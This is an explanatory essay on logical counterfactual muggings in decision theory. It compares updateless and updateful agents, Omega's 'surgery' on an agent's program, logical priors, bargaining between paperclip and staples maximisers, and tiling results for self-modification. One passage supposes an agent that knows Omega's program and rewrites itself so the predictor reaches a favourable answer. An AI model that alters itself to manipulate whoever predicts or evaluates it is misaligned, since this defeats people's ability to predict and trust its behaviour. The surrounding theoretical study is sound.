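The checking policy does no better than never paying against an Omega that performs surgery. If the digit is odd, the altered copy refuses to pay, so the agent gets no reward. If it is even, the real agent refuses and loses nothing.

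If Omega uses the true digit, the checking policy is better than always paying unless the agent is certain that the digit is odd. With credence p that the digit is odd, checking is worth $10,000 × p, and always paying is worth $100 × (1 − p) less.

An agent may not know which method Omega uses. If its credence in surgery is s, the checking policy is worth $5,000 × (1 − s), and always paying is worth $4,950 under either method. Checking is better only if s is below 1%. Compared with always paying, the agent gains $50 by checking if Omega uses the true digit and loses $4,950 if it doesn't.

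When Omega uses the true digit, updateful and updateless agents respond to the offer in the same way. An updateful agent that computes an even digit keeps its money. If it computes an odd digit and Omega still asks for $100, it can infer that it is in Omega's simulation, where paying loses no real money and earns the real agent $10,000. As long as it cares about the real agent's money, it follows the checking policy too. So two people who disagree about whether to pay in the logical mugging may just be imagining different predictors.

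### Which part of the program should Omega change?

The surgery looks simple in the example because the program tests the digit in one visible place. Nesov acknowledges that a real agent's program might be obscure machine code with no separate expression for the digit's parity. He answers that when an agent considers what it would do if the digit were even, it is referring to a particular part of its own reasoning, and Omega should change that part.

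Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the offer concerned the 10,000th positive integer, or the number 0. If so, we have to say what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Dai concluded that no objective fact settles what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were. Omega's answer has to be more or less arbitrary, depending on how its program works. An agent that knew Omega's program, and wanted the reward enough, would rewrite itself so that Omega reached the favourable answer. Dai argued that if we count such offers when we judge decision procedures, no procedure is reflectively consistent, because any of them could meet an Omega that gives it a reason to change.

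Nesov replied that the cases differ only in degree. Most of what an agent knows has nothing to do with the 10,000th digit of pi, so the digit's influence is fairly easy to trace. The parity of 1 affects far more of the agent's knowledge, which makes the surgery difficult and unintuitive, but he saw no point at which the idea stops making sense.

In an exchange under the post about multiplication, a commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The answer can depend on how the product is calculated. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 38, with 8 in the units column and 3 in the tens. But the commenter also asked what would happen if the multiplication were in binary, where 3 × 3 need not appear as a step. Someone who adds 13 + 13 + 13 also never uses the altered fact, and gets 39. Nesov responded by asking "Which 3*3?", since the fact has to be located somewhere in the system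 doing the calculation.

This helps Dai's case more than Nesov's. Two agents might give the same answer to every real question and still respond differently to surgery, because they reach their answers in different ways. With a physical coin, Omega can give both agents the same false report and compare what they do.

Martín Soto's draft report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), quoted in a comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, considers what happens if Omega tries the same with a digit. Omega tells a simulated agent that the digit is even, but the agent works out the parity for itself, sees that Omega has lied and perhaps concludes that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would also have to falsify the agent's calculation, and Soto sees no principled way to single out the part of a computation that computes the parity.

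Suppose an agent has stored the sum of the first 10,000 digits of pi and the sum of the first 10,001. Their difference is 5. If Omega changes the output of `Pi(10001)` to 4 and leaves the sums alone, the agent can notice the mismatch. Omega could change the second sum too, but the agent may have other figures that depend on it. The supposition "suppose the digit were even" doesn't specify how far the changes should spread, so someone has to decide.

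Another participant in that discussion replied that some part of the computation obviously computes the parity, so the question is meaningful even if it is hard to answer. That is true of a program as simple as Nesov's, but in an agent that uses the digit in many calculations, several different sets of changes might each reasonably represent an even digit.

With a general theory of logical counterfactuals, Omega could work out which changes to make. Soares and Fallenstein considered drawing a graph of how algorithms depend on one another, changing one point in it and tracing the effects. They found it unclear how to draw the graph or how changing one point should affect the rest, and they were not sure that a satisfactory theory exists.

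Schwarz suggests a way around part of the problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory, an agent has to suppose that its decision algorithm returns something it does not return, which is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", since some possible agents do pay. This would work for suppositions about the agent's choice but not for suppositions about the digit, because pi has the same digits in every possible world.

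### Using the shorter proof

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later LessWrong post, argues that an agent should arrange in advance for its successors to pay. A commenter, jacobt, objected that the offer is not well defined. If the digit is odd and Omega asks whether the agent would have paid "had the digit been even and you verified this", the question has no answer, because an agent that verified the digit would have found that it was odd. If the agent doesn't verify the digit, Omega can lie about it. Omega could also ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own faculties.

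Another participant proposed that Omega should compare proofs. Suppose that the digit is odd, and that the agent's program computes the digit and pays if it is even. A few lines of reasoning from the assumption "the digit is even" show that the program pays. The same assumption implies that the program refuses, but only because the assumption contradicts the axioms. To prove that the program refuses, we first have to prove that the digit is odd, which may take about as many steps as computing the digit. Omega should go with the shorter proof and predict that the agent would pay.

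This rule can't give two conflicting answers that both have short proofs if the digit is hard to compute. Let D be the length of the shortest proof that the digit is odd. Let a be the length of the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays", and b the length of the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Joining the last two proofs gives a proof that the digit is odd, because the agent can't both pay and refuse. So D can't exceed a + b by more than a few steps. If D is 1,000,000 and a is 200, then b must be at least about 999,800. The rule therefore answers jacobt's question, as long as the agent's program is much simpler than the calculation of the digit.

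The reply in the thread was that the rule in effect compares a proof about the agent with a proof about the digit. If someone found a very short proof of the digit's parity, a and b might both be close to D, and the rule would give no clear verdict. It is unclear why the agent should lose its reward because pi turned out to be easier than expected. One answer was that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would agree in advance to a deal that depends on whether 1 equals 1, because anyone could work out the answer before agreeing. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the validity of the offer depend on the agent as well as the question, so the same digit could be a fair logical coin for a short program but not for a very complicated one.

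Even when the proof lengths differ greatly, the shorter proof can mislead. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* responds to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. It gives two statements, φ and ψ, for which arithmetic proves "if φ then ψ" but not "if φ then not ψ". Intuitively, though, ψ is not what would happen if φ were true. A variation limits how long the agent in the example searches for proofs. Arithmetic then also proves "if φ then not ψ", but only with a long proof, so a rule that favours short proofs would still give the wrong answer.

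### Offers that specify the prediction

Dai's objection applies when nobody has said how Omega makes its prediction. Several versions of the offer avoid this objection by giving Omega a question with an ordinary answer.

Dai pointed out one of them himself. Omega can predict what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even, by running the agent's program with that message as its input. For an agent that can't check the digit, this works just like the coin, so *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* says that such an agent should agree to pay. An agent that can check finds that the message is false in the simulation and true in reality. It can therefore tell the two apart and earn $5,000 in advance value with the checking policy.

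Nesov describes another version, in which Omega picks the digit's position at random. Suppose Omega could have drawn either 10,000 or 10,001 and has drawn 10,001. It now asks what the agent's program would do with 10,000. The digit in that position really is even, so the agent can check it without finding a contradiction. Always paying is worth $4,950 and the checking policy is worth nothing. However, an agent that pays in this version is declining to update on a physical fact, namely which number Omega drew. It might pay here and still think it absurd to pay when the only uncertainty is mathematical.

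The uncertainty stays mathematical if Omega makes its prediction before it learns the answer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know one bit, a 0 or a 1, that the agent knows. The predictor assigns each value a probability of one half. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward R, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

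The predictor needs only an ordinary conditional probability:

P(takes $5 | bit is 0) = P(takes $5 and bit is 0) / P(bit is 0).

The denominator is one half, so the ratio is defined. If the predictor knew that the bit was 1, the denominator would be zero and the ratio undefined. Always taking $10 is worth $10 if it earns no reward. If the agent takes $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1, and the predictor expects this, the policy is worth 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + R), or $7.50 + R/2. This is better than always taking $10 whenever the reward R is more than $5. But an updateful agent that knows the bit is 0 takes the $10.

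The same arrangement works for pi if Omega predicts the agent's choice before it computes the digit. Omega may have a mistaken conditional credence, but it doesn't have to imagine a world in which pi is different.

| How Omega predicts | Best policy in advance | An updateful agent that learns the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| It tells the agent "even", and the agent can't check | Always pay | Refuses |
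| It tells the agent "even", and the agent can check | Pay only if one's own calculation shows an odd digit | Refuses, as the best policy prescribes |
| It runs the agent on another position, where the digit is even | Always pay | Refuses |
| It alters a part of the program that the offer specifies | Always pay | Refuses, if it trusts its calculation |
| It uses its credences from before it computed the digit | Always pay | Refuses |
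| It asks what the agent would do "if the digit were even", with no method given | Undefined | Undefined |

Only the versions with specified surgery or an early prediction test whether an agent should act on its own proof. In both, the agent can compute the digit, the uncertainty was mathematical from the start, and the policy that is best in advance differs from what an updateful agent does. The surgery version also requires that the agent have no other way to find the digit that would expose the change.

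A fair test also depends on how Omega chose its question. Like the bookmaker who sells only losing tickets, Omega might ask only about even digits, in which case an agent that always pays loses $100 every time. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to make the offer doesn't depend on the digit. Suppose the agent isn't sure of this and gives credence f to a rigged question. A policy of paying is then worth

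(1 − f) × $4,950 − f × $100,

which is positive as long as f is below about 0.98. A commenter on the later post suggested removing the doubt with a coin toss that decides whether Omega asks for money on an even digit or on an odd one. That protects the agent from a rigged question, but the agent could then know the digit from the beginning and still value paying at $4,950, because its uncertainty would be about the coin.

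## Whether an agent should keep its old logical credences after computing the answer

A logical counterfactual mugging has definite payoffs if Omega predicts the agent's choice before computing the digit. An agent with a credence of one half in each answer then values the policy of paying at $4,950. If the agent later computes the digit and finds that it is even, it has to choose between losing $100 and losing nothing. Everyone agrees that it should now believe the digit is even, but they disagree about which credences it should use to value its policies. An agent that still uses its old credences is updateless about computations, which *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* calls *logical updatelessness*.

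### Writing a program to face Omega

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, gave the best-known argument for keeping the old credences. It appears in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* and in a comment on a related post by Wei Dai. He imagines an agent that writes a program to face Omega in its place.

1. A good decision procedure does whatever the agent would have committed itself to doing beforehand.
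2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor, a program that acts for the agent and passes its winnings back.
3. The agent cannot compute the digit when it writes the program, but the program will have time to compute it.
4. For this problem, the agent has only one thing to settle about the program, which is whether it pays when Omega asks.
5. A program that pays earns the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Writing that program is therefore the same as accepting a straight bet on those terms.
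6. An agent with a credence of one half in each answer should accept the bet, so it should write a program that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

By the first premise, an agent that meets Omega in person should also pay. The bet is worth taking at any credence in "odd" above about 1%, so the argument doesn't depend on a credence of exactly one half.

An updateful agent can agree with everything after the first premise. Before it knows the digit, it too would write a program that pays. But if Omega asked the agent itself to pay after it had computed the digit, the agent would refuse. It therefore lacks reflective consistency, since it would hand the decision to a program that reasons differently. Slepnev thought avoiding this would require an unchanging logical prior, which records how much the program's creator cared about each possible answer when writing the program.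 He found this conclusion startling, because to a program with enough computing power, Omega's request looks like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

A commenter on his post argued that if decision theory is supposed to tell us what kind of program to write, a fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer, but that it is much harder to say what an agent should do if it is already running and knows the digit. The first premise assumes that both questions have the same answer. Another commenter asked whether anyone had proved that agents always do better by acting as they would have committed themselves to act. Someone replied that no such proof is possible without some restriction, since a universe could punish agents for exactly that behaviour.

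Nesov questioned the fourth premise. The agent can refer to the digit without knowing it, so it could write a program that computes the digit and chooses accordingly, instead of settling on a single yes or no. Slepnev at first thought this defeated his argument, but then changed his mind. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so a program that Omega asks can already infer that the digit is even. It would never use a rule for what to do if asked when the digit is odd. Nesov accepted that the only decision was whether to pay when asked, but thought the program should refuse.

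Slepnev also suggested that his argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent doubt about mathematics. An agent could escape the conclusion by declining to bet on digits it hasn't computed. That would be expensive, because the agent would also have to turn down ordinary bets that risk $100 to win $10,000 and seem to win about half the time.

### Paperclips against staples

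Slepnev was responding to a problem from Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent wakes up as a paperclip maximiser, which wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have given control to a staples maximiser, in a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The agent checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

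| Millionth digit | Who receives control | Result of keeping control | Result of handing it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

A staples maximiser now asks for control. It argues that before the agent knew the digit, it would have wanted a deal in which whoever received control gave it to the other. With a credence of one half in each answer, that deal was worth

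0.5 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips,

whereas if each kept what it received, the agent could expect only 0.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9. The deal was ten billion times better. But now that the agent knows the digit is odd, keeping control brings 10^10 paperclips and handing it over brings none.

How much the deal is worth in advance depends on what the staples maximiser would have done if the digit had been even. Suppose it would have handed over control with probability q if the paperclip maximiser's policy is to do the same, and with probability r if it isn't. Handing over control is then the better policy in advance whenever q exceeds r by more than one part in ten billion. If the staples maximiser's behaviour is unrelated to the paperclip maximiser's, q equals r and the paperclip maximiser gains nothing by handing over control.

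Dai found both answers uncomfortable. If the staples maximiser is right, the agent should honour deals that it never made but would have made when it knew less mathematics. If the staples maximiser is wrong, Dai asks whether the agent should also have refused the exchange before it knew the digit, when it seemed an excellent deal. An updateful agent would answer that it should sign a binding agreement before it knows the digit, but keep control if nobody offers one in time.

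Dai also gives a more practical case, in which two people building an AI together are deciding which goals to give it. They could agree now on how much weight each person's goals receive, without knowing how capable the system will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them. Or they could let the system set the weights later, when it knows more. By the staples maximiser's reasoning, they could also bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

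### What both sides know

Nesov at first replied that the paperclip maximiser should keep control. In his account, agents in different situations coordinate by setting aside only the knowledge they don't share. In the ordinary mugging, the agent after heads and the agent after tails differ only in how the coin fell. Each can set that fact aside, work out the best policy for both, and then use the fact to look up its own part.

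The digit of pi is different because both maximisers can compute it and use it when they work out their joint policy. They see that the digit is odd, so the staples maximiser never receives control and has nothing to trade. On this view, the agent may use anything the other side also knows, and doesn't have to return to what it knew when it could have made a commitment.

Dai replied by changing the timing so that Omega explains the arrangement before the agent can compute the digit. Omega then offers to replace the agent with one that will later hand over control. Accepting gives the agent a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10. Dai asked what decision theory could justify refusing. An agent that accepts the replacement but would otherwise have kept control is in the same position as Slepnev's programmer.

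This persuaded Nesov that he was confused. Learning the digit seemed to make the agent worse off whatever the digit was, and he thought there should be some way to keep the chance of getting the 10^20. He suggested that the problem might involve four agents: the two maximisers as they really are, and the two as they would be if the digit were even. The four don't have the digit in common, so they would ignore it and make the exchange. Later he went back to his original answer, because only the side with control could give the 10^20 to the other side, and once it knows its position it has no reason to give anything away. He then added a note saying he had changed his mind again.

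His explanation of how the prize disappears is correct, but it also applies to ordinary uncertainty. Two homeowners can agree to share the cost of a fire, but if either learns beforehand which house will burn, the agreement falls through, and both were better off not knowing. Nobody concludes that the homeowner whose house is safe must pay anyway. A loss from learning something too early shows that an updateful agent would sometimes want to postpone a calculation until it had signed a contract, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent should ignore what it learned.

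Slepnev tried to defend handing over control without appealing to impossible worlds. He argued that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent that might meet many Omegas, each with a different digit, does better by always cooperating. He admitted that this was cheating. Nesov objected that the agent would then be cooperating with players in other games, and Slepnev agreed that cooperation was right to the extent that the games could not be separated. The argument has the same limit as the version of the mugging in which Omega draws the digit's position at random. The reason to cooperate comes from other real games, so the argument doesn't settle what to do if there is only one game and one digit.

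### Learning where one is, and learning what exists

In the discussions of both posts, Nesov and others looked for a difference between learning how a coin fell and learning a digit. An agent may care about many possible worlds, including some where a certain box is empty and others where it is full. If the agent opens the box and finds it empty, it learns that it is in one of the worlds with an empty box. The worlds with a full box are still among the worlds it cares about, and an updateless agent still counts what happens there.

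A working calculator is different because all working calculators in the collection's worlds show the same result. If one shows that the millionth digit of pi is even, the agent learns that the collection contains no world where the digit is odd and Omega pays out $10,000. Nesov concluded that after a coin toss the other branch exists and has equal value, while the branch with a different digit doesn't exist and has no value.

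UDT was designed for observations that tell an agent where it is within a fixed collection of worlds. If an observation can also change what is in the collection, the value of a whole policy depends on which observation the agent has made. One comment compares this to an agent learning that it was mistaken about its own goals. The agent could then evaluate its policy both as it would have before the observation and as it does afterward. The commenter doesn't know how to balance the two evaluations, though in this puzzle the answer seems to be not to pay.

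This is a good reason to refuse only for someone who thinks the other outcome of a coin toss really exists. Nesov stipulated in his original mugging that it doesn't, so the $10,000 is as unreal there as it is with a digit of pi. Slepnev made a similar point when a commenter proposed treating only quantum coins as fair, replying that agents with limited computing power in a deterministic universe would still see events that look random to them. Someone who would pay after a deterministic coin toss therefore needs a different reason to refuse after computing the digit. They could say that the coin might have landed differently and the digit couldn't have been different, but then they have to explain why a merely possible world should matter.

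Another objection to a logical prior is that agents care about worlds, and a mathematical statement only partly describes a world. On that view, it makes no sense to ask how much an agent cares about "the digit is odd".

In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, DiGiovanni tentatively suggests why people might be updateless about logic. If an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds, rather than as a physical object in the real one, it might make sense to follow a policy that doesn't update even on the first digit of pi. DiGiovanni finds this kind of updatelessness bizarre, and thinks it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to represent physical processes.

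Slepnev's argument doesn't depend on that picture. A programmer who thinks of herself as a physical person and cares only about her own bank balance still has a reason to write a program that pays. But she has a reason to pay in person only if the first premise is true, and DiGiovanni doubts that premise too. He is sceptical that rationality requires an agent's choices at different times to be consistent, and he cites Brian Hedden's work on *time-slice rationality*, the view that what an agent should rationally do depends only on its state at that time.

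### How far back should the agent go?

Dai asked what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the agent should keep a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit, it's not obvious why it shouldn't also keep one it would have made before it knew these facts.

Slepnev proposed using the agent's credences from the first moment at which it could make a fully general commitment. For a program, those credences reflect what its programmer knew. A programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth would write a program that pays when Omega's offer depends on the millionth and refuses when it depends on the first. The program can therefore ignore a world where 1 + 1 is 3, because its programmer gave that world no credence. It may still have to pay when the offer depends on a fact that it finds just as obvious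 as 1 + 1 = 2, if the programmer could not work that fact out.

The trouble with this proposal is that it makes the right action depend on what the programmer happened to know. Suppose two identical programs both know that the millionth digit is even, but only one of their programmers had looked it up. Under Slepnev's rule, that programmer's program keeps its $100 and the other pays, although Omega makes them the same offer and they would reason about it the same way from then on.

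Going back further, by making the agent forget the axioms of arithmetic, doesn't produce a neutral starting point either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* points out that a sufficiently powerful predictor would still have the digits of pi in its probabilities. A short program generates all the digits, so a predictor that favours simple patterns and has seen a long run of them expects the rest to follow. To have a credence of one half that a digit is even, the agent has to return to a time when it hadn't done enough computing, whatever axioms it accepted.

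Cole Wyeth took up the same question in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), after a week of conversations with people who work on UDT, who disagreed about how far back an agent should go. He thinks the strongest view, and perhaps the original one, is that it should go back as far as possible, even to before it existed, because whoever decided to create it may have reasoned about its code. At that point the agent would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reasoning.

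Wyeth's main objection is that early beliefs can be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent with reasonable starting credences can expect evidence to correct its mistakes, but an updateless agent always evaluates its policies using its starting credences. Wyeth says that if these credences cover mathematics, the agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a mathematical fact.

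For example, suppose an agent begins with a credence of 0.02 that 7 × 8 is 54 and 0.98 that it is 56. Omega asks it for $100 because the product is 56, and says that it would have paid $10,000 if the product had been 54 and the agent was the kind that pays. By the starting credences, paying is worth

0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102,

so the agent pays, even after it has learned the multiplication tables and can see how it came to make the mistake. On a straight bet the old error would do less damage, because the agent can choose a policy of betting on whatever its later calculation shows. Wyeth's objection is therefore strongest for offers that depend on what the agent would have done with a different answer. It also applies to Slepnev's argument, which never required the programmer's credences to be sensible.

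Wyeth allows that someone might find starting credences that make almost every commitment look bad until the agent knows enough to judge it. He suggests an alternative, called *Son of EDT* on LessWrong, in which the agent uses everything it currently knows, including its mathematics, to choose the policy it will follow from now on. If it expects a logical mugging and can't yet compute the digit, it commits to pay, but if it first hears of the offer after computing the digit, it refuses. It never has to act on mathematical beliefs it had already abandoned when it committed.

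He grants that this approach has some of the same problems. An agent that can modify itself freely might do so as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. He hopes that it would need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should modify itself, and would be wiser by then. The procedure it ends up with might also be a collection of separate commitments that nobody could state as a theory.

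### Updating on computations but not on observations

An agent could also update on its computations while remaining updateless about its observations, as a commenter proposes under the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024). Such an agent would pay after observing a coin toss but refuse after computing a digit of pi. The post itself argues that there is probably no fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness.

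| Agent | Coin mugging, with no warning | Digit mugging, after the agent has computed the digit | Digit mugging announced before the agent can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful about everything | Refuses | Refuses | Binds itself to pay, if it can |
| Updates on computations only | Pays | Refuses | Binds itself to pay, if it can |
| Updateless about everything | Pays | Pays | Pays without binding itself |

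The commenter gives two reasons for setting the limit there. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the problems of this kind that are likely to come up in practice. However, it does badly in a world with many logical muggings. Each refusal gives up an expected $4,950, or nearly 5 × 10^19 paperclips in Dai's problem, by the agent's credences before it computed the digit. The commenter accepts this because such offers seem rare. An agent that expects one can also protect itself, for instance by creating another agent that will pay.

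The claim that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking is too strong. If the two maximisers can sign a contract today and compute the digit tomorrow, each does better by not computing it until they have signed. The proposal does prevent a different problem, in which an agent benefits from having committed to things before thinking about them.

Soto objects that computation and observation are not sharply distinct, and cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued against dividing truths into those of meaning and those of fact. The commenter replies that a practical definition is enough. Under this definition, the agent has a starting distribution over universes and a channel through which it receives observations. It is updateless about those observations but updates on any calculation it performs internally.

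That definition is clear, but it makes the agent's choice depend on how it got the answer. If the agent reads "even" on a calculator, it has made an observation, so it pays Omega. If it then does the same calculation in its head, it refuses. This might be tolerable for an agent that does all its own mathematics, but it is harder to defend for one that could do a calculation either on an internal processor or on a machine across the room.

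Soto's more serious worry is about bargaining with other agents, where each side can gain by committing first because whoever comes second has to adapt. He thinks situations equivalent to the logical mugging might be common there, even if Omega's version is not. An agent that always acts on its latest calculations gives up the chance to commit early, and it can't be sure that others will do the same. The commenter answers that bargaining looks more like a case where being updateless about logic leads to terrible decisions. Soto doesn't deny the danger, and he also doubts that the agent can rely on a separate commitment device, because it would have to choose the commitment before it had done much thinking and could choose badly.

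### When an agent would leave its own procedure alone

Slepnev's case for a fixed logical prior depended on reflective consistency, which UDT's supporters had long claimed as one of its advantages. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) observe that nobody had published a theorem showing that UDT is reflectively consistent, and they prove several. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them.

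Their first theorem is about the corrected version of UDT, which compares whole policies. Some actions in their model are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to some later observation. For every policy that includes self-modifications, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without them, by having the agent behave that way from the start. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. That condition on utility is a fairness assumption, which excludes the universe that punishes agents for how they think.

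Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. They want results that allow for an earlier agent that can't predict what the later one will do. Slepnev's programmer, for example, can't predict most of what her program will compute. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time but still uses the starting credences.

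For that version, they prove that the agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself as long as it avoids coordination failures like the one in the $10-or-$20 game. A later theorem replaces that broad assumption with several narrower ones. The agent needs to know only that its later choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also be able to judge the value of its best later action before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

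These theorems support one part of Slepnev's argument. They all assume that the agent keeps using its starting credences, so they don't cover an agent that replaces them after a calculation. Slepnev's programmer example shows why they can't, since an agent that updates on computations would prefer to write a program that doesn't. But the theorems deal with uncertainty about observations, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that something similar holds for uncertainty about computations. They also share Wyeth's worry about early beliefs. A logical inductor can start with almost any credences, and they call the starting credences of such an agent "terrible". An agent that never wanted to change its procedure could therefore still be relying on bad credences.

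They would like the agent to act on later calculations whenever that helps, and illustrate this with a mugging that uses a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. All values of the coin's bias are equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some demonstration tosses. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads on the final toss is below 10/11.

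If the agent sees ten demonstration tosses all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12. The agent's best choice depends on how Omega treats the demonstration.

- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw. Paying is then worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, or about −$0.83, so even an updateless agent refuses.
- Omega may instead pay out with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would pay, counting every demonstration it might have seen. Ten heads had a starting probability of 1/11. A policy that includes paying in that case gains 1/2 × 1/11 × $100, or about $4.55, and costs 1/11 × 11/12 × $10, or about $0.83. The updateless agent pays.

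So an updateless agent acts on the demonstration exactly when Omega takes the demonstration as given in its prediction. As in the agreement result of the first section, the agent chooses as if it had updated when its choice barely affects the probabilities of the observations or the expected utility after any observation other than the one it has made. In mathematics, this would let an agent act on its own proof in nearly every situation. It would return to its earlier credences only when its choice affects what it receives under a different answer.

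Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make this work for computations, partly because it isn't clear what should count as an observation. An agent that thinks for another hour may revise thousands of credences without learning any single new fact. Its policy would have to assign an action to each complete set of credences it might have. But a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's credences is much longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability to, so the agent can't use the inductor's probabilities to work out how likely each set is. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's probabilities to these long sentences. Even with that extension, the agent needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from each action in each state, and the researchers have only conjectures about how to provide those beliefs.

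## Procedures that compute for a straight bet and still pay in the mugging

An agent that updates on its computations bets well on digits it can work out, but it refuses to pay in the logical mugging. Slepnev took this problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2013, and his *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describe what he and Christiano came up with. They wanted a single procedure that would calculate a digit of pi before answering a straight bet on it, but would pay in a counterfactual mugging on the same digit even if it could calculate the digit.

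Such a procedure has to keep a logical prior inherited from creators with less computing power, but it must not bet as if it knew as little as they did.

### Choosing an answer or choosing a program

Suppose a bet costs $1 and returns $3 if the millionth digit of pi is even. The agent has a credence of one half in each answer and can compute the digit for 10 cents. Accepting blindly is worth

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

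Computing first, and accepting only if the digit is even, is worth

0.5 × $2 − $0.10 = $0.90.

The computation is worth its cost because it saves the agent from buying losing tickets. If a ticket costs k and the agent's credence in "even" is p, the expected saving is k × (1 − p), which is 50 cents here. An agent with a credence of 0.95 would save only 5 cents, so it should buy the ticket without computing.

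A procedure that ranks its possible outputs by a fixed logical prior has two outputs here, "accept" and "decline", worth 50 cents and nothing. It accepts at once and gives up the extra 40 cents. Computing the digit first wouldn't help, because its prior still assigns probability one half to "even" after it has proved that the digit is odd. It would still value accepting at 50 cents, and so it would accept and lose a dollar. An updateless agent that reads the digit on a screen avoids this mistake because its policy can prescribe a different act for each thing it might see, but the agent's own calculation doesn't count as an input of that kind.

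The solution is to rank programs instead of outputs. "Compute the digit and accept if it is even" is a single program, worth 90 cents under the prior. In the mugging, where Omega asks for $100 on an even digit, a program that pays is worth $4,950. A program that computes the digit and refuses if it is even is worth $0, before counting the cost of the computation.

| Procedure | Straight bet | Logical mugging |
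|---|---|---|
| Updates on its computations, then picks an output | Computes first: $0.90 | Refuses: $0 |
| Picks an output by a fixed logical prior | Accepts blindly: $0.50 | Pays: $4,950 |
| Picks a program by a fixed logical prior | Runs a program that computes first: $0.90 | Runs a program that pays: $4,950 |

The last procedure gives both answers Slepnev wanted while using a credence of one half throughout. The program it picks uses the true digit only where doing so has a higher value in advance. In the straight bet, knowing the digit prevents a loss. In the mugging, an agent could use the digit only to refuse, and Omega would predict the refusal and withhold the reward.

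### Three attempts to build a logical prior

A logical prior has to give some probability to "the millionth digit is even" when the digit is in fact odd. The workshop notes suggest a distribution over *theories*, each consisting of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Some of these theories would be inconsistent without the agent's creators knowing it.

Benja Fallenstein and Christiano already had a way to build a distribution over consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and goes through all possible statements one at a time. If the theory so far neither proves nor disproves a statement, the method adds either the statement or its negation, chosen at random. The resulting distribution can't represent doubt about pi for an agent that accepts arithmetic, since the axioms of arithmetic settle every digit.

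The first attempt at the workshop relaxed the test for consistency. A theory is *locally consistent* if it has no short proof of a contradiction. Arithmetic with a false claim about a distant digit can pass this test, because exposing the contradiction takes a long calculation. However, the method can reach a theory to which neither a statement nor its negation can be added. Suppose "short" means under 1,000 steps, and a theory yields a contradiction 600 steps after some statement is added and 700 steps after its negation is added. Joining the two proofs shows that the theory was already inconsistent, but the joint proof takes about 1,300 steps, so the theory passed the test. It fails once either the statement or its negation is added. The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but gave up because they saw no way to ensure that each statement's probability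 would settle.

In their second attempt, they considered theories that take a side on every statement and gave each one a *quality* between 0 and 1. A theory's quality is the probability that it meets a local consistency requirement drawn at random. Consistent theories score 1, and a theory with one well-hidden contradiction might score almost as high. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it.

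Omega also needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. The participants tried saying that B would be true if A were true whenever "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. This definition can give contradictory answers. Arithmetic, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, so we can add either "arithmetic is consistent" or "arithmetic is inconsistent" to its axioms without creating a contradiction. Both combinations have quality 1, so the definition implies that if the axioms were true, arithmetic would be both consistent and inconsistent.

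The third attempt used random proofs. Slepnev and Christiano started from the idea that spurious proofs, like the one that made Medium look best for a program that always outputs Low, depend on first simulating the whole agent. Natural proofs don't need that simulation, so they tend to be shorter.

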